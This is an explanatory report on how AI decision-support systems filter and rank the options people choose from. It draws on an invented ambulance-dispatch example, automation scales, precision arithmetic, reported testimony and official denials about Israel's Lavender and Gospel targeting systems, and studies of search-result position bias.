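# How AI decision-support systems shape the options and rankings people decide from

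## What a decision-support system does between the data and the decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions, lists or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, lenders to sort loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and armed forces to find and rank targets. Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026), while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

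In all these fields, a person makes the final decision. By then, the software has usually determined which options the person sees, in what order, which one is highlighted and what evidence appears beside it. A doctor, judge or commander who picks from a prepared list is still choosing, but only among options that other people have set through the software.

### What counts as decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses the term "decision-support system" broadly. Its 2024 report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and prefaced by the ICRC's own observations, covers software that informs decisions about whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and which strategy to follow.

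A plain database only returns the records its user asks for. A dispatcher who asks for every ambulance on shift gets the full list and must compare them herself. Software becomes decision support when it applies a built-in standard of what is relevant or better. The boundary is not sharp, since a saved search that hides some of the vehicles is already a small filter.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The same image-recognition model could be used in such a weapon, where its output can release a missile, or in a decision-support system, where its output puts a mark on somebody's screen.

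International policy talks and national rules have concentrated on weapons. The US Department of Defense's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action (military plans offered to a commander as alternatives). Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame this gap on a flawed presumption that such software preserves human judgement because it only shapes the use of force rather than carrying it out. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, has since compared such software with autonomous weapons on law, policy and the risk of unintended harm.

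Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that words like "support" and "assist" imply that the software helps, when in many instances it seems to diminish the human role. They keep the term "decision support" because it is widely used, and this report does so for the same reason and with the same reservation.

A rule-based decision-support system follows instructions that people wrote, so the same input always gives the same result. One example is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples. It might label an object a missile because the object resembles things labeled "missile" in its training data. A machine-learning system can handle problems for which nobody could write the rules, but its users will find it harder to explain a given output, and the ICRC adds that it is more prone to fail in ways that testing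 cannot anticipate.

Decision-support systems also differ in what they give their users. Wood and colleagues separate systems that process intelligence, for instance by picking out vehicles in satellite images, from systems that nominate or recommend targets. Both kinds influence the decision, because even a system that only picks out vehicles determines which vehicles the analyst looks at.

### From data to approval at an ambulance desk

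In a hypothetical example, a woman calls the ambulance desk in a mid-sized town to say that her father has chest pain. Twenty-three ambulances are on shift.

The software first collects the address, the position of each vehicle, its status (free, on a job, at hospital), the qualifications of its crew and the state of the traffic. This selection of data already limits the options. The fire station round the corner from the caller has a defibrillator and a crew who can use it, but the database holds only ambulances, so the software will never list the fire engine as an option.

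The program then scores every candidate, in this case by the estimated minutes to the caller's door. Unlike many other scores, a driving time is based on distances and speeds that anyone can check afterwards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns military commanders that predictions about how people will interact, unlike those based on physical laws, lack accurate models and directly observed data. Both kinds of prediction, such as "six minutes away" and "likely to attack tonight", may look equally reliable on a screen.

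The filter determines the option set, which is the list of candidates the dispatcher will see. Here it keeps the 14 vehicles whose status is "free". Nine of those have a paramedic aboard, and three of the nine can arrive within the ten-minute cut-off. The dispatcher does not see the other twenty ambulances. One of them is number 17, whose crew is cleaning a stretcher at the hospital. It could reach the caller in five minutes, one for the crew to get ready and four to drive, whereas the fastest vehicle on the list needs six. The filter excludes number 17 because its status is "at hospital".

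The program ranks the three remaining ambulances by arrival time (six, seven and nine minutes) and recommends the first. Somebody had to choose arrival time as the measure, even if it seems obvious. If the six-minute ambulance is the last free one east of the river, a designer who cared about cover for the rest of the town might have ranked the seven-minute one first.

The system then displays three rows. The top row is green and has a "send" button beside it, while the full fleet is two menus away. The dispatcher can approve the green row, pick one of the others, or reject all three and search by hand.

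She may well be glad of the help, because comparing 23 vehicles from memory would take time the patient does not have, and most of the twenty left out would have been poor choices anyway. Armed forces give much the same reason for using AI to filter larger amounts of information. In the University of Amsterdam interview *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock describes more drone footage, open-source material and reports from human sources than people can process without AI. Some filtering is necessary, but there is disagreement over who sets the filter and whether the person deciding can see what it removed.

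In older military practice, different people often carried out these steps, and each could question the previous person's work. Holland Michel raises the concern, which the ICRC takes up, that one complex system can combine several analyses into a single output. Besides classifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, such a system may report 85 per cent confidence that it is a hostile tank and propose striking it with long-range artillery. The only judgement left to the officer who receives this output is whether to rely on the system. Saving time is a large part of the appeal. By some estimates that Holland Michel cites, a search and analysis of targets that took hours could take minutes.

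### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-level scale of automation that describes these differences, as part of a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table uses the wording from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which separates listing the options from narrowing them more clearly than the original did.

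| Level | What the computer does | At the ambulance desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The dispatcher works from a wall map and a radio |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives | All 23 ambulances appear |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Three appear |
| 4 | Suggests one | One appears, as advice |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The order goes out when the dispatcher presses "send" |
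| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out after 15 seconds unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A message says which ambulance has left |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only where its program provides for it | She hears of unusual cases |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | Nobody staffs the desk |

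Governments and companies often defend a system by saying that it keeps a "human in the loop", which normally means that nothing happens until a person acts. That is true at levels 2 through 5, whether a dispatcher looks at 23 ambulances or a single green button. At level 6 the system acts unless the person objects, and many writers call this "human on the loop", though some still say "in the loop". The phrase therefore covers very different systems, and readers can't tell from it how many options the person saw or whether she could have found the others.

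Rating a whole system at a single level can also mislead. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four jobs separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. On that approach, the ambulance desk is at level 5 for sending the vehicle, but its filter is at roughly level 8, because it removes twenty ambulances by itself and the dispatcher learns which ones only if she looks. An inspector who examined only the last step would see that the dispatcher has a genuine choice but would miss the automatic filtering before it.

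*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, argues that AI shifts workflows more than it replaces human decisions outright, by pushing sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system. If that is right, as the ambulance desk example suggests, counting the humans at the end of the process is a poor test of human control.

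### Choice architecture

The designers of the ambulance screen were doing what economists and lawyers call choice architecture, which means arranging and presenting options in ways that influence what people choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the term in *Nudge* (2008). Their example was a school cafeteria, where the dishes must stand in some order and that order affects what the children eat. Every arrangement has some influence, so a display is not neutral just because nobody designed it deliberately.

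In the doctoral law thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock (2026) applies the idea to military systems that use machine learning. Woodcock argues that even if the people who assess a strike keep the capacity to decide, the technology may "enable and constrain the choice architectures within which decisions are made". It can enable as well as constrain because a commander with a good system can consider targets and alternatives that no staff could have found in time. Woodcock also examines the framing of information, the triggering of cognitive biases, and "seamless decision spaces", in which speed, complexity and opacity play a part.

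In the interview with the University of Amsterdam, legal scholar Woodcock argues that commanders need time to hesitate, since weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes experience, intuition and values, and that the speed of AI can take that time away. This is not an experimental finding, but it identifies a part of choice architecture that wouldn't appear in a screenshot, which is the time a person has to decide.

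### The six phases of the US joint targeting cycle

A military target passes through more hands than an ambulance call. The US armed forces describe the process as a joint targeting cycle (Joint Publication 3-60, in its 2018 edition), and NATO's version is close to it. The cycle has six phases:

1. End state and commander's objectives: the leadership defines what the operation should achieve.
2. Target development and prioritisation: staff identify possible targets, verify them and put them in order.
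3. Capabilities analysis: planners compare the available means of attack and their likely effects, including harm to civilians.
4. Force assignment: the commander commits particular aircraft, artillery or other means to the target.
5. Mission execution: the assigned forces carry out the attack and check that it still complies with the law and the rules of engagement.
6. Assessment: staff examine the results and adjust later operations.

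The phases overlap, and staff return to earlier ones as information changes. Decision support could in principle serve any of them. According to Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, militaries are reportedly bringing AI-enabled systems into several phases, particularly the second, third and fifth, though armed forces publish little about what their software does at each step. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that a system may propose targets or calculate the collateral damage to expect from an attack. These examples fit the second and third phases well. The Maven Smart System, which is US targeting software, is a system of this kind.

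The commander usually becomes fully involved in the fourth phase. By then, the second phase has produced a ranked list of targets, and the third has assigned weapons and casualty estimates to them. Dorsey doubts that a commander in that position can still decide independently, because the system may present a few targets or plans without showing how many alternatives existed or how it ranked them. The law still leaves the judgement, and responsibility for it, with the people who plan and decide on the attack.

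War on the Rocks (2026), an American outlet on defence and strategy, calls this danger the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. A person with automation bias misjudges the options shown, whereas in the triage trap some options never appear, and studying the screen more carefully will not reveal them. The outlet blames institutions that value speed over deliberation, and says the software lets them act on that preference quickly.

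How serious the problem is depends on whether the hidden options include one the dispatcher would have chosen, and on how strongly the order, the green row and the ticking clock push her towards one of the three that remain. The number of hidden options does not measure this. The software at the ambulance desk hid 20 of the 23 vehicles, but if number 17 had been out on a call, she would have lost nothing that mattered. For both the dispatcher and the commander with a target list, the question is how much of the decision other people have already made through the software.

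## How a score and a cut-off decide what the operator sees

The filter at the ambulance desk used facts that a dispatcher could check by radioing the crew. Many other filters sort people or objects by something no record contains, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group or whether a borrower will repay. The software has to estimate how likely that is, and somebody has to decide how high the estimate must be before the operator sees the case.

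### From records to flags

Suppose an agency wants to find the 1,000 members of a group in a population of 100,000. It starts with the records it holds, perhaps of phone contacts, addresses, payments and journeys. Members who leave few such records will be hard to find, however the later steps work. Errors from outdated records also carry through every later step, and one outdated record reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

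The developers then choose what the model should predict. They cannot train it on membership, because nobody has a full list of members. Instead they use a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for the thing they want to know, such as a name on an existing list of suspects. A hospital that uses past spending as a proxy for illness will underestimate how sick patients are if they could not afford treatment. An agency with the wrong people on its suspect list will find more people like them.

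An agency often has some confirmed members but no confirmed non-members. Developers can then use positive-unlabeled learning, in which the model compares everyone with the confirmed members. Everyone else counts as unknown, a mix of non-members and undiscovered members. Common versions assume that the confirmed members are a fair sample of all members. This is seldom true of intelligence files, because agencies know most about the people they were already watching.

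Each person gets a score, say from 1 to 100. Someone who scores 80 resembles the confirmed members more closely than someone who scores 70. A score of 80 does not mean that 80 in 100 such people are members, unless somebody has checked the scores against known outcomes and adjusted them.

Finally the agency sets a cut-off, and the software flags everyone who scores above it. Where to set it depends on which errors the agency minds more, which the scores don't show, and in practice on how many cases its staff can review. Ten reviewers who spend half an hour on each case get through 160 cases in an eight-hour day. If the software flags more people than that, the agency can raise the cut-off, hire more reviewers, let a queue build up or spend less time on each case.

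### Precision and sensitivity

Precision is the share of flagged people who really belong to the group. Sensitivity is the share of the group that the filter flags.

Suppose the agency's filter catches 90% of the 1,000 members and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000 people. It produces 900 correct flags, 990 false positives and 100 missed cases. Sensitivity is 90%, but precision is only 48% (900 out of 1,890). More than half of the people on the list do not belong there, because there are so many non-members that 1% of them outnumber the members on the list.

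The agency now lowers the cut-off, so that the filter catches 97% of members and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else.

| | Stricter cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 970 |
| False positives | 990 | 2,970 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 30 |
| Length of the list | 1,890 | 3,940 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 97% |
| Precision | 48% | 25% |
| Working days for ten reviewers | 12 | 25 |

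The looser cut-off finds 70 more members but adds 1,980 false positives, about 28 for each extra member. A hospital might accept that ratio if a flag leads to a blood test and a missed case leads to a death, but the ratio is much harder to justify if a flag can lead to an air strike.

Precision also depends on how rare the group is. If only 100 of the 100,000 people belonged to it, the stricter filter would flag 90 of them along with 999 others, and precision would drop to 8% even though the model was the same. A precision figure measured on one population or at one cut-off may therefore be badly wrong for another.

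Accuracy can be misleading here. If it means the share of all decisions that are correct, the stricter filter classifies 98.9% of people correctly, while software that flagged nobody would classify about 99% correctly.

### The cases that reviewers never see

If reviewers examine all 1,890 cases on the list and make no mistakes, they remove the 990 false positives and keep the 900 real members, raising precision from 48% to 100%. Sensitivity stays at 90%, because the 100 missed members were never on the list. Reviewers' mistakes can only reduce the number of real members kept. If they wrongly reject one in 20, they keep 855. The sensitivity of the whole process equals the filter's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewers', so review alone cannot raise it above the filter's. Staff may still hear of a missed member from an informant or some other source, provided that the agency still accepts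 reports from them.

Missed cases harm different people depending on what the filter looks for. If it looks for targets, a missed case is a fighter whom the army does not attack, which mainly harms the army's own side. The civilians at risk are among the false positives, and a good reviewer can take them off the list.

Now suppose the filter flags buildings that show signs of civilians, such as phones in use or laundry on a roof. If it misses an occupied house, the planners will believe the house is empty, and studying the flagged buildings won't reveal the mistake. The people with the legal duty to verify a target may therefore lack the evidence that would have stopped them from attacking it.

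### Why the errors stay hidden

A lender finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it turned down would have. It then trains its next model on the accepted applicants.

The agency's data has the same gap. Suppose the 100 missed members sent messages by courier and hardly used a phone, while the 900 members whom the reviewers confirmed all used phones. The agency adds these 900 cases to its training data, which strengthens the link between phone use and membership, so the next model gives people who rely on couriers lower scores than before. Testing the filter against the agency's own files would also be misleading. The filter caught all 900 members whom the agency has confirmed, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100% when it is really 90%.

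Even a careful agency may not know what lies below the cut-off, because it records outcomes mainly for the people it reviewed, and the filter determined who those people were. To find out, it would have to show reviewers some rejected candidates as well.

### What six officers said about Lavender

The fullest public account of a military filter of this kind concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Guardian's report of the same month, copied in the AI Incident Database, draws on the same six officers, so it adds no new witnesses.

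The investigation, which the AI Incident Database also holds as *‘Lavender’* (2024), describes software that analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The developers trained it on the characteristics of known operatives. One source, who had worked with the data science team, said the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learnt from people who communicate as civilians do.

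Another officer, whom the report calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the known cases may have been a poor guide to the junior members the army now wanted to find. This is an inference, and the testimony does not cover what the developers did about it.

The army changed its targeting policy before it came to rely on software. In earlier wars, the officers said, it marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, and staff could investigate the few dozen names one at a time. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a potential target. The list then ran to tens of thousands of names, too many for staff to investigate individually.

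About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90% of the sample to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's output. The sources said that from then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for a rating.

The 90% figure measures precision, so it describes only people above the cut-off. Nobody below the cut-off was sampled, so the figure doesn't show how many operatives the software missed. How the checkers defined affiliation is a bigger weakness than chance, since a random sample of 300 would normally come within three or four percentage points of the truth. One source complained that the definition was vague, leaving it unclear whether it included a man who had left Hamas or one who helped it without pay.

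The cut-off also moved. B. described constant pressure to supply targets and said that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets, but the number kept changing with the definition of an operative. When the definition was broad, he said, police and civil defence workers began to appear among them.

A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 false positives, roughly one in 620 of Gaza's residents. The testimony does not specify which cut-off the sample used. If it was stricter than the one that produced the peak figure, there were probably more false positives, because the people added by a lower cut-off are much less likely to belong to the group, as the invented example shows. The 37,000 figure is not a count of strikes or deaths, since the army did not attack everyone the software marked.

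B. said that he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving approval. He checked only that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one person could review the invented agency's 1,890 cases in ten and a half hours, compared with 945 hours at half an hour each.

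Checking that each person on the list is a man can remove only women. According to B., the most common error occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, which this check could not catch. If half of the 990 false positives in the invented example were women, the check would still leave 495 wrongly flagged men on the list.

In the invented agency, a shortage of reviewers raises the cut-off, whereas the officers described a shortage of targets that lowered it. One officer recalled that because the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes. He said he did this on his own initiative and that "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

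In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an openly argued analysis in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) traces this pressure to the top of the government. The article relies on an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, in which the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, which is more than 400 a day and over twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. The total does not show how many of those targets came from Lavender or any other software.

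The officers also described a second cut-off, for civilian deaths. They said that in the first weeks the army allowed itself to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. B. recalled that this limit fell to five, which made it difficult to attack family homes, and then rose again. The army relied on automated software to estimate how many people were inside a house, and according to the investigation, its counts were inaccurate. If the software undercounts the occupants, a reviewer cannot tell from the screen that anyone is missing.

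Some of the six defended the method. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant and that an army has to accept some margin of error. They were comparing the method with exhausted and grieving people working in a hurry. That comparison should be tested by measuring the errors of both methods on the same cases, but nobody has published such a test.

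The accounts don't fully agree on timing. The investigation dates the sweeping approval to about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for attacks on homes.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) call it "completely false" that their software selects targets autonomously or that they use it in breach of international law. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and say an entry in it cannot be the sole basis for treating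 somebody as a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides on the strike after a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. The IDF also say their rules do not permit strikes by category, which contradicts the testimony about fixed numbers of civilian deaths.

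The statement also argues that the tools, by bringing relevant information together, should leave analysts better informed and less likely to make mistakes. Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and conceals them among civilians, so analysts have to work through vast amounts of information from many sources.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but the officers described a system that does this. Besides this anonymous testimony, +972 and Local Call obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, while people make the final decisions.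 The investigation does not quote him as naming Lavender, so he may have meant other software. The military may also distinguish between suggesting a suspect and identifying one.

The disagreement about human review is harder to settle because the military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Soldiers under pressure may well have skipped required steps, but the officers said the army itself had approved the shortcut.

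### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, does for buildings roughly what the officers say Lavender does for people. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* (extract in Longreads, 2023) reported that the system could "generate" targets almost automatically and far faster than earlier methods. Wood and colleagues list bridges, tunnels and power installations among the objects it covers, and mention that Israel has compared its software to a glorified Excel sheet.

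The IDF's official description of the Gospel is close to that of its critics. The IDF statement says the tool has been in operational use since 2021, combines separate datasets, and suggests that the analyst focus on certain objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". It is therefore a filter, however thoroughly the analyst examines each suggestion. The statement doesn't give figures for how many suggestions analysts reject or how long they spend on each one. The law blog Opinio Juris, in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), noted that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

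### Reporting and research since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the Israeli military's digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It had material beyond the officers' testimony, including personal data on Gaza's residents that the military had put online, apparently in error.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning, which starts from a small number of confirmed militants. He calls the result a statistical "likeness" on a scale of 1 to 100. His co-author, the legal scholar Woodcock, describes the same number as a probability of membership or closeness to an armed group. The difference matters because a likeness score becomes a probability only after somebody has checked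 it against outcomes. Rehak says his knowledge of the data comes from journalists, so the interview explains how the reported system would work but does not independently confirm the reports.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists the 10% error rate, which it calls a "10% identification error margin", among the features that expand coercive power in Gaza, together with loose definitions of a military target. The officers' testimony supports only an estimate of false positives in one sample at one time.

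New testimony appeared in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA* premiered in Venice. According to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), 24 Israeli military and intelligence insiders speak in the film. Some describe AI-based systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the army then bombed at home at night, knowing that their families would die too. The film has many more witnesses than the six in the Lavender investigation, but they are also anonymous, and Abraham, who reported that investigation, directed the film with Rachel Szor. It is unclear whether any of the six are among the 24.

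Without privileged access, it is still difficult to establish what part such a system played in a particular strike, as Nadibaidze and her co-authors warned in 2024. An outside researcher would need the scores, the cut-off used that day, the reviewer's record and a reliable finding about who was killed.

The last of these may not exist. In *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber reports a further claim from +972's analysis: whenever a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist, which removed any chance of checking the software's errors. This claim is second-hand and comes from a hostile source. If it is accurate, the gap in the army's data is worse than the gap in the lender's, because the lender at least learns when an accepted borrower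 defaults. If such records were ever added to the training data, a civilian the software had marked by mistake would count as a confirmed militant.

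## How options are ranked and how the order affects choice

The program at the ambulance desk ranked three vehicles by a single measure, arrival time. Most decisions involve several conflicting measures. A military planner may have to compare plans that differ in what they achieve, how long they take and how many people they harm. Decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank such plans for the person who decides, as Wood and colleagues note. To rank them, the software has to turn several measures into one order.

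### Adding up a score

A simple and common method is the weighted sum. The software puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the results:

S = w1·benefit + w2·speed − w3·harm

Harm has a minus sign because it counts against a plan. The table scores two invented plans with two sets of weights.

| | Benefit | Speed | Harm | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
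|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plan B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

With the first set of weights, plan A gets 0.45 for benefit and 0.27 for speed, loses 0.12 for harm, and ranks first. With the second set, plan B ranks first, although the facts about the plans are the same in both columns. Data cannot show which weights are right, because the weights express how much harm a given benefit or gain in speed is worth.

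If the weights for benefit and speed stay at 0.5 and 0.3, plan A leads until the weight for harm passes 0.34. An operator who sees only "A: 0.60, B: 0.53" cannot know this. A machine-learning system may have no list of weights to look up, because it learned how to rank options from past choices. With language models, the order of the options in the input can also affect which one the model ranks first.

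Like the weights, the scale can change which plan comes first. Suppose harm means expected civilian casualties, 30 for plan A and 5 for plan B, and the software divides each figure by the largest on the list, which is 50 and belongs to a third plan. This gives the harm figures in the table, and with the second set of weights plan B leads by 0.38 to 0.30. If somebody then adds a slow and not very useful plan with 100 expected casualties, the software divides by 100 instead. The harm figures for A and B fall to 0.30 and 0.05, and plan A now leads by 0.42 to 0.40, even though nobody would choose the new plan. A fixed scale prevents this, but somebody still has to decide where the scale ends.

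### What a single scale hides

A weighted sum lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. With the first set of weights, an extra 0.1 of speed offsets an extra 0.15 of harm, which is seven or eight casualties on the scale that ends at 50. The formula makes this trade-off every time it runs, though its designers may never have considered whether a modest gain in speed is worth that many casualties.

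The formula also gives the fiftieth casualty the same weight as the first, and it cannot set an absolute limit, because enough benefit can outweigh any harm. An army that wants to rule out any attack on a working hospital therefore needs a separate rule that removes such plans from the list. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to prefer the objective less dangerous to civilians when two offer a similar military advantage, but a weighted sum may rank the more dangerous one first because it is quicker to attack.

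There is still a case for expressing such values as numbers. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), divide a choice into four steps: listing the alternatives, defining the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding what each result is worth. They would give the first three to software, with occasional human input, partly because people are bad at estimating probabilities. They would reserve the fourth for people.

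In their example, a commander values destroying an enemy aircraft carrier at 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet at −500. She should then be indifferent between destroying one carrier without losses and destroying two carriers but losing two jets. If she strongly prefers one of these, she should change the points because they don't reflect her values. Developers could help her find the right figures by showing her realistic hypothetical choices. If she settles on −500 for a jet, a 12% chance of losing one counts as 60 points against a plan.

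DeWees and colleagues argue that every decision to attack already assigns a value to lives and to the objective, whether or not anyone writes those values down. Writing them down makes a particular commander answerable for them. This is a good reply to the objection that lives should never be put into numbers, but only if the commander sets the values herself or at least knows what they are. The three officers accept this condition and warn against letting machines obscure the trade-offs.

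Their division of labour has a weakness, because if software lists the alternatives, the commander can assign values only to the results that the software includes. They would also let commanders set their values in advance so that systems can act at machine speed when necessary, but a commander who does this may not have considered the specific target that the system later faces.

### How far down the list people read

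Once the software has put the options in order, the order influences the choice. Researchers on web search describe this with the examination model, which splits the chance of choosing an item into two parts:

P(choose the item at rank k) = P(examine rank k) × P(choose the item once examined)

Suppose an analyst always reads the first candidate on a list but reads the fifth only 40% of the time. She would pursue the first in 30% of the cases where she reads it, and the fifth in 60%. Overall, she will pursue the first candidate 30% of the time and the fifth only 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). If the two swap places, she will pursue the less convincing candidate 12% of the time and the more convincing one 60% of the time, although her opinion of each is the same as before.

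Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of students at Cornell University who used Google to answer ten questions. The first experiment produced usable eye data for 29 students. When they clicked on the top result, they had already looked at the second result 57% of the time, the third 30% and the fifth only 9%. Attention also dropped after about the sixth result because only five or six fit on the screen without scrolling, so attention depended on the size of the window as well as rank.

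The examination model assumes that rank affects whether people look at an item but not what they think of it once they have looked. The eye-tracking data cast doubt on this assumption, because students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. However, Google may simply have put the better result first.

To find out, Joachims and colleagues ran a second experiment with 22 new students. Some saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts only the cases where a student clicked just one of the top two results.

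| | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Judges preferred the first | 34 | 2 |
| Judges preferred the second | 15 | 9 |

If position had no influence, students would have chosen the more promising result at the same rate whether it came first or second. They chose it 34 times out of 36 when it came first and only 9 times out of 24 when it came second. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because the students seemed to rely on Google's judgement over their own. The numbers are small, and the 60 clicks are weaker evidence than clicks from 60 different people would be, because the same student could contribute several.

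When the whole page was in reverse order, the students looked at more results, and the average rank of those they clicked went from 2.7 to 4.0, so they did not follow the order blindly.

In a German replication, students relied less on the order of results. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, tested the same three arrangements with 25 students in 2016. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, 55% in second place and 50% at the bottom of the page. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. However, students spent 38 seconds on the reversed page, compared with 17 seconds on the normal one.

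Most of these students were taking library and information courses, which probably made them better searchers than average. They also rated the results themselves after each search, so some may have given higher ratings to results they had clicked. Schultheiß and colleagues argue that using the students' own ratings makes the findings more valid than using outside judges would. Both studies found that position affects choice, but they disagree about whether it can outweigh a person's own view of two results she has read.

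Search engines also learn from clicks, so a position effect in one ranking can carry over into the next. If the software counts every click as a preference, it favors the top results partly because they were already at the top. Joachims and colleagues suggested a more cautious interpretation, in which someone who skips the second result and clicks on the third probably prefers the third to the second. Comparisons of this kind agreed with the judges' preferences 81% of the time in the first experiment, compared with 90% agreement between judges. A targeting system that learned from officers' approvals would need a similar correction, or it would treat the effect of its own ranking as evidence of what officers want.

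### Search rankings and opinions

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, tested whether the order of search results could change voting preferences. In five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, they found that biased rankings could shift these preferences by 20% or more.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later study by Epstein and Li (2024), shows that these percentages are easy to misread. Epstein and Li recruited 1,137 US residents who had no strong opinions on their assigned topic (artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality). Participants had up to 15 minutes to read about it on a mock search engine, which offered every group the same 30 real web pages and varied only their order. One group saw the pages favouring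 one side first, another saw them in the opposite order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

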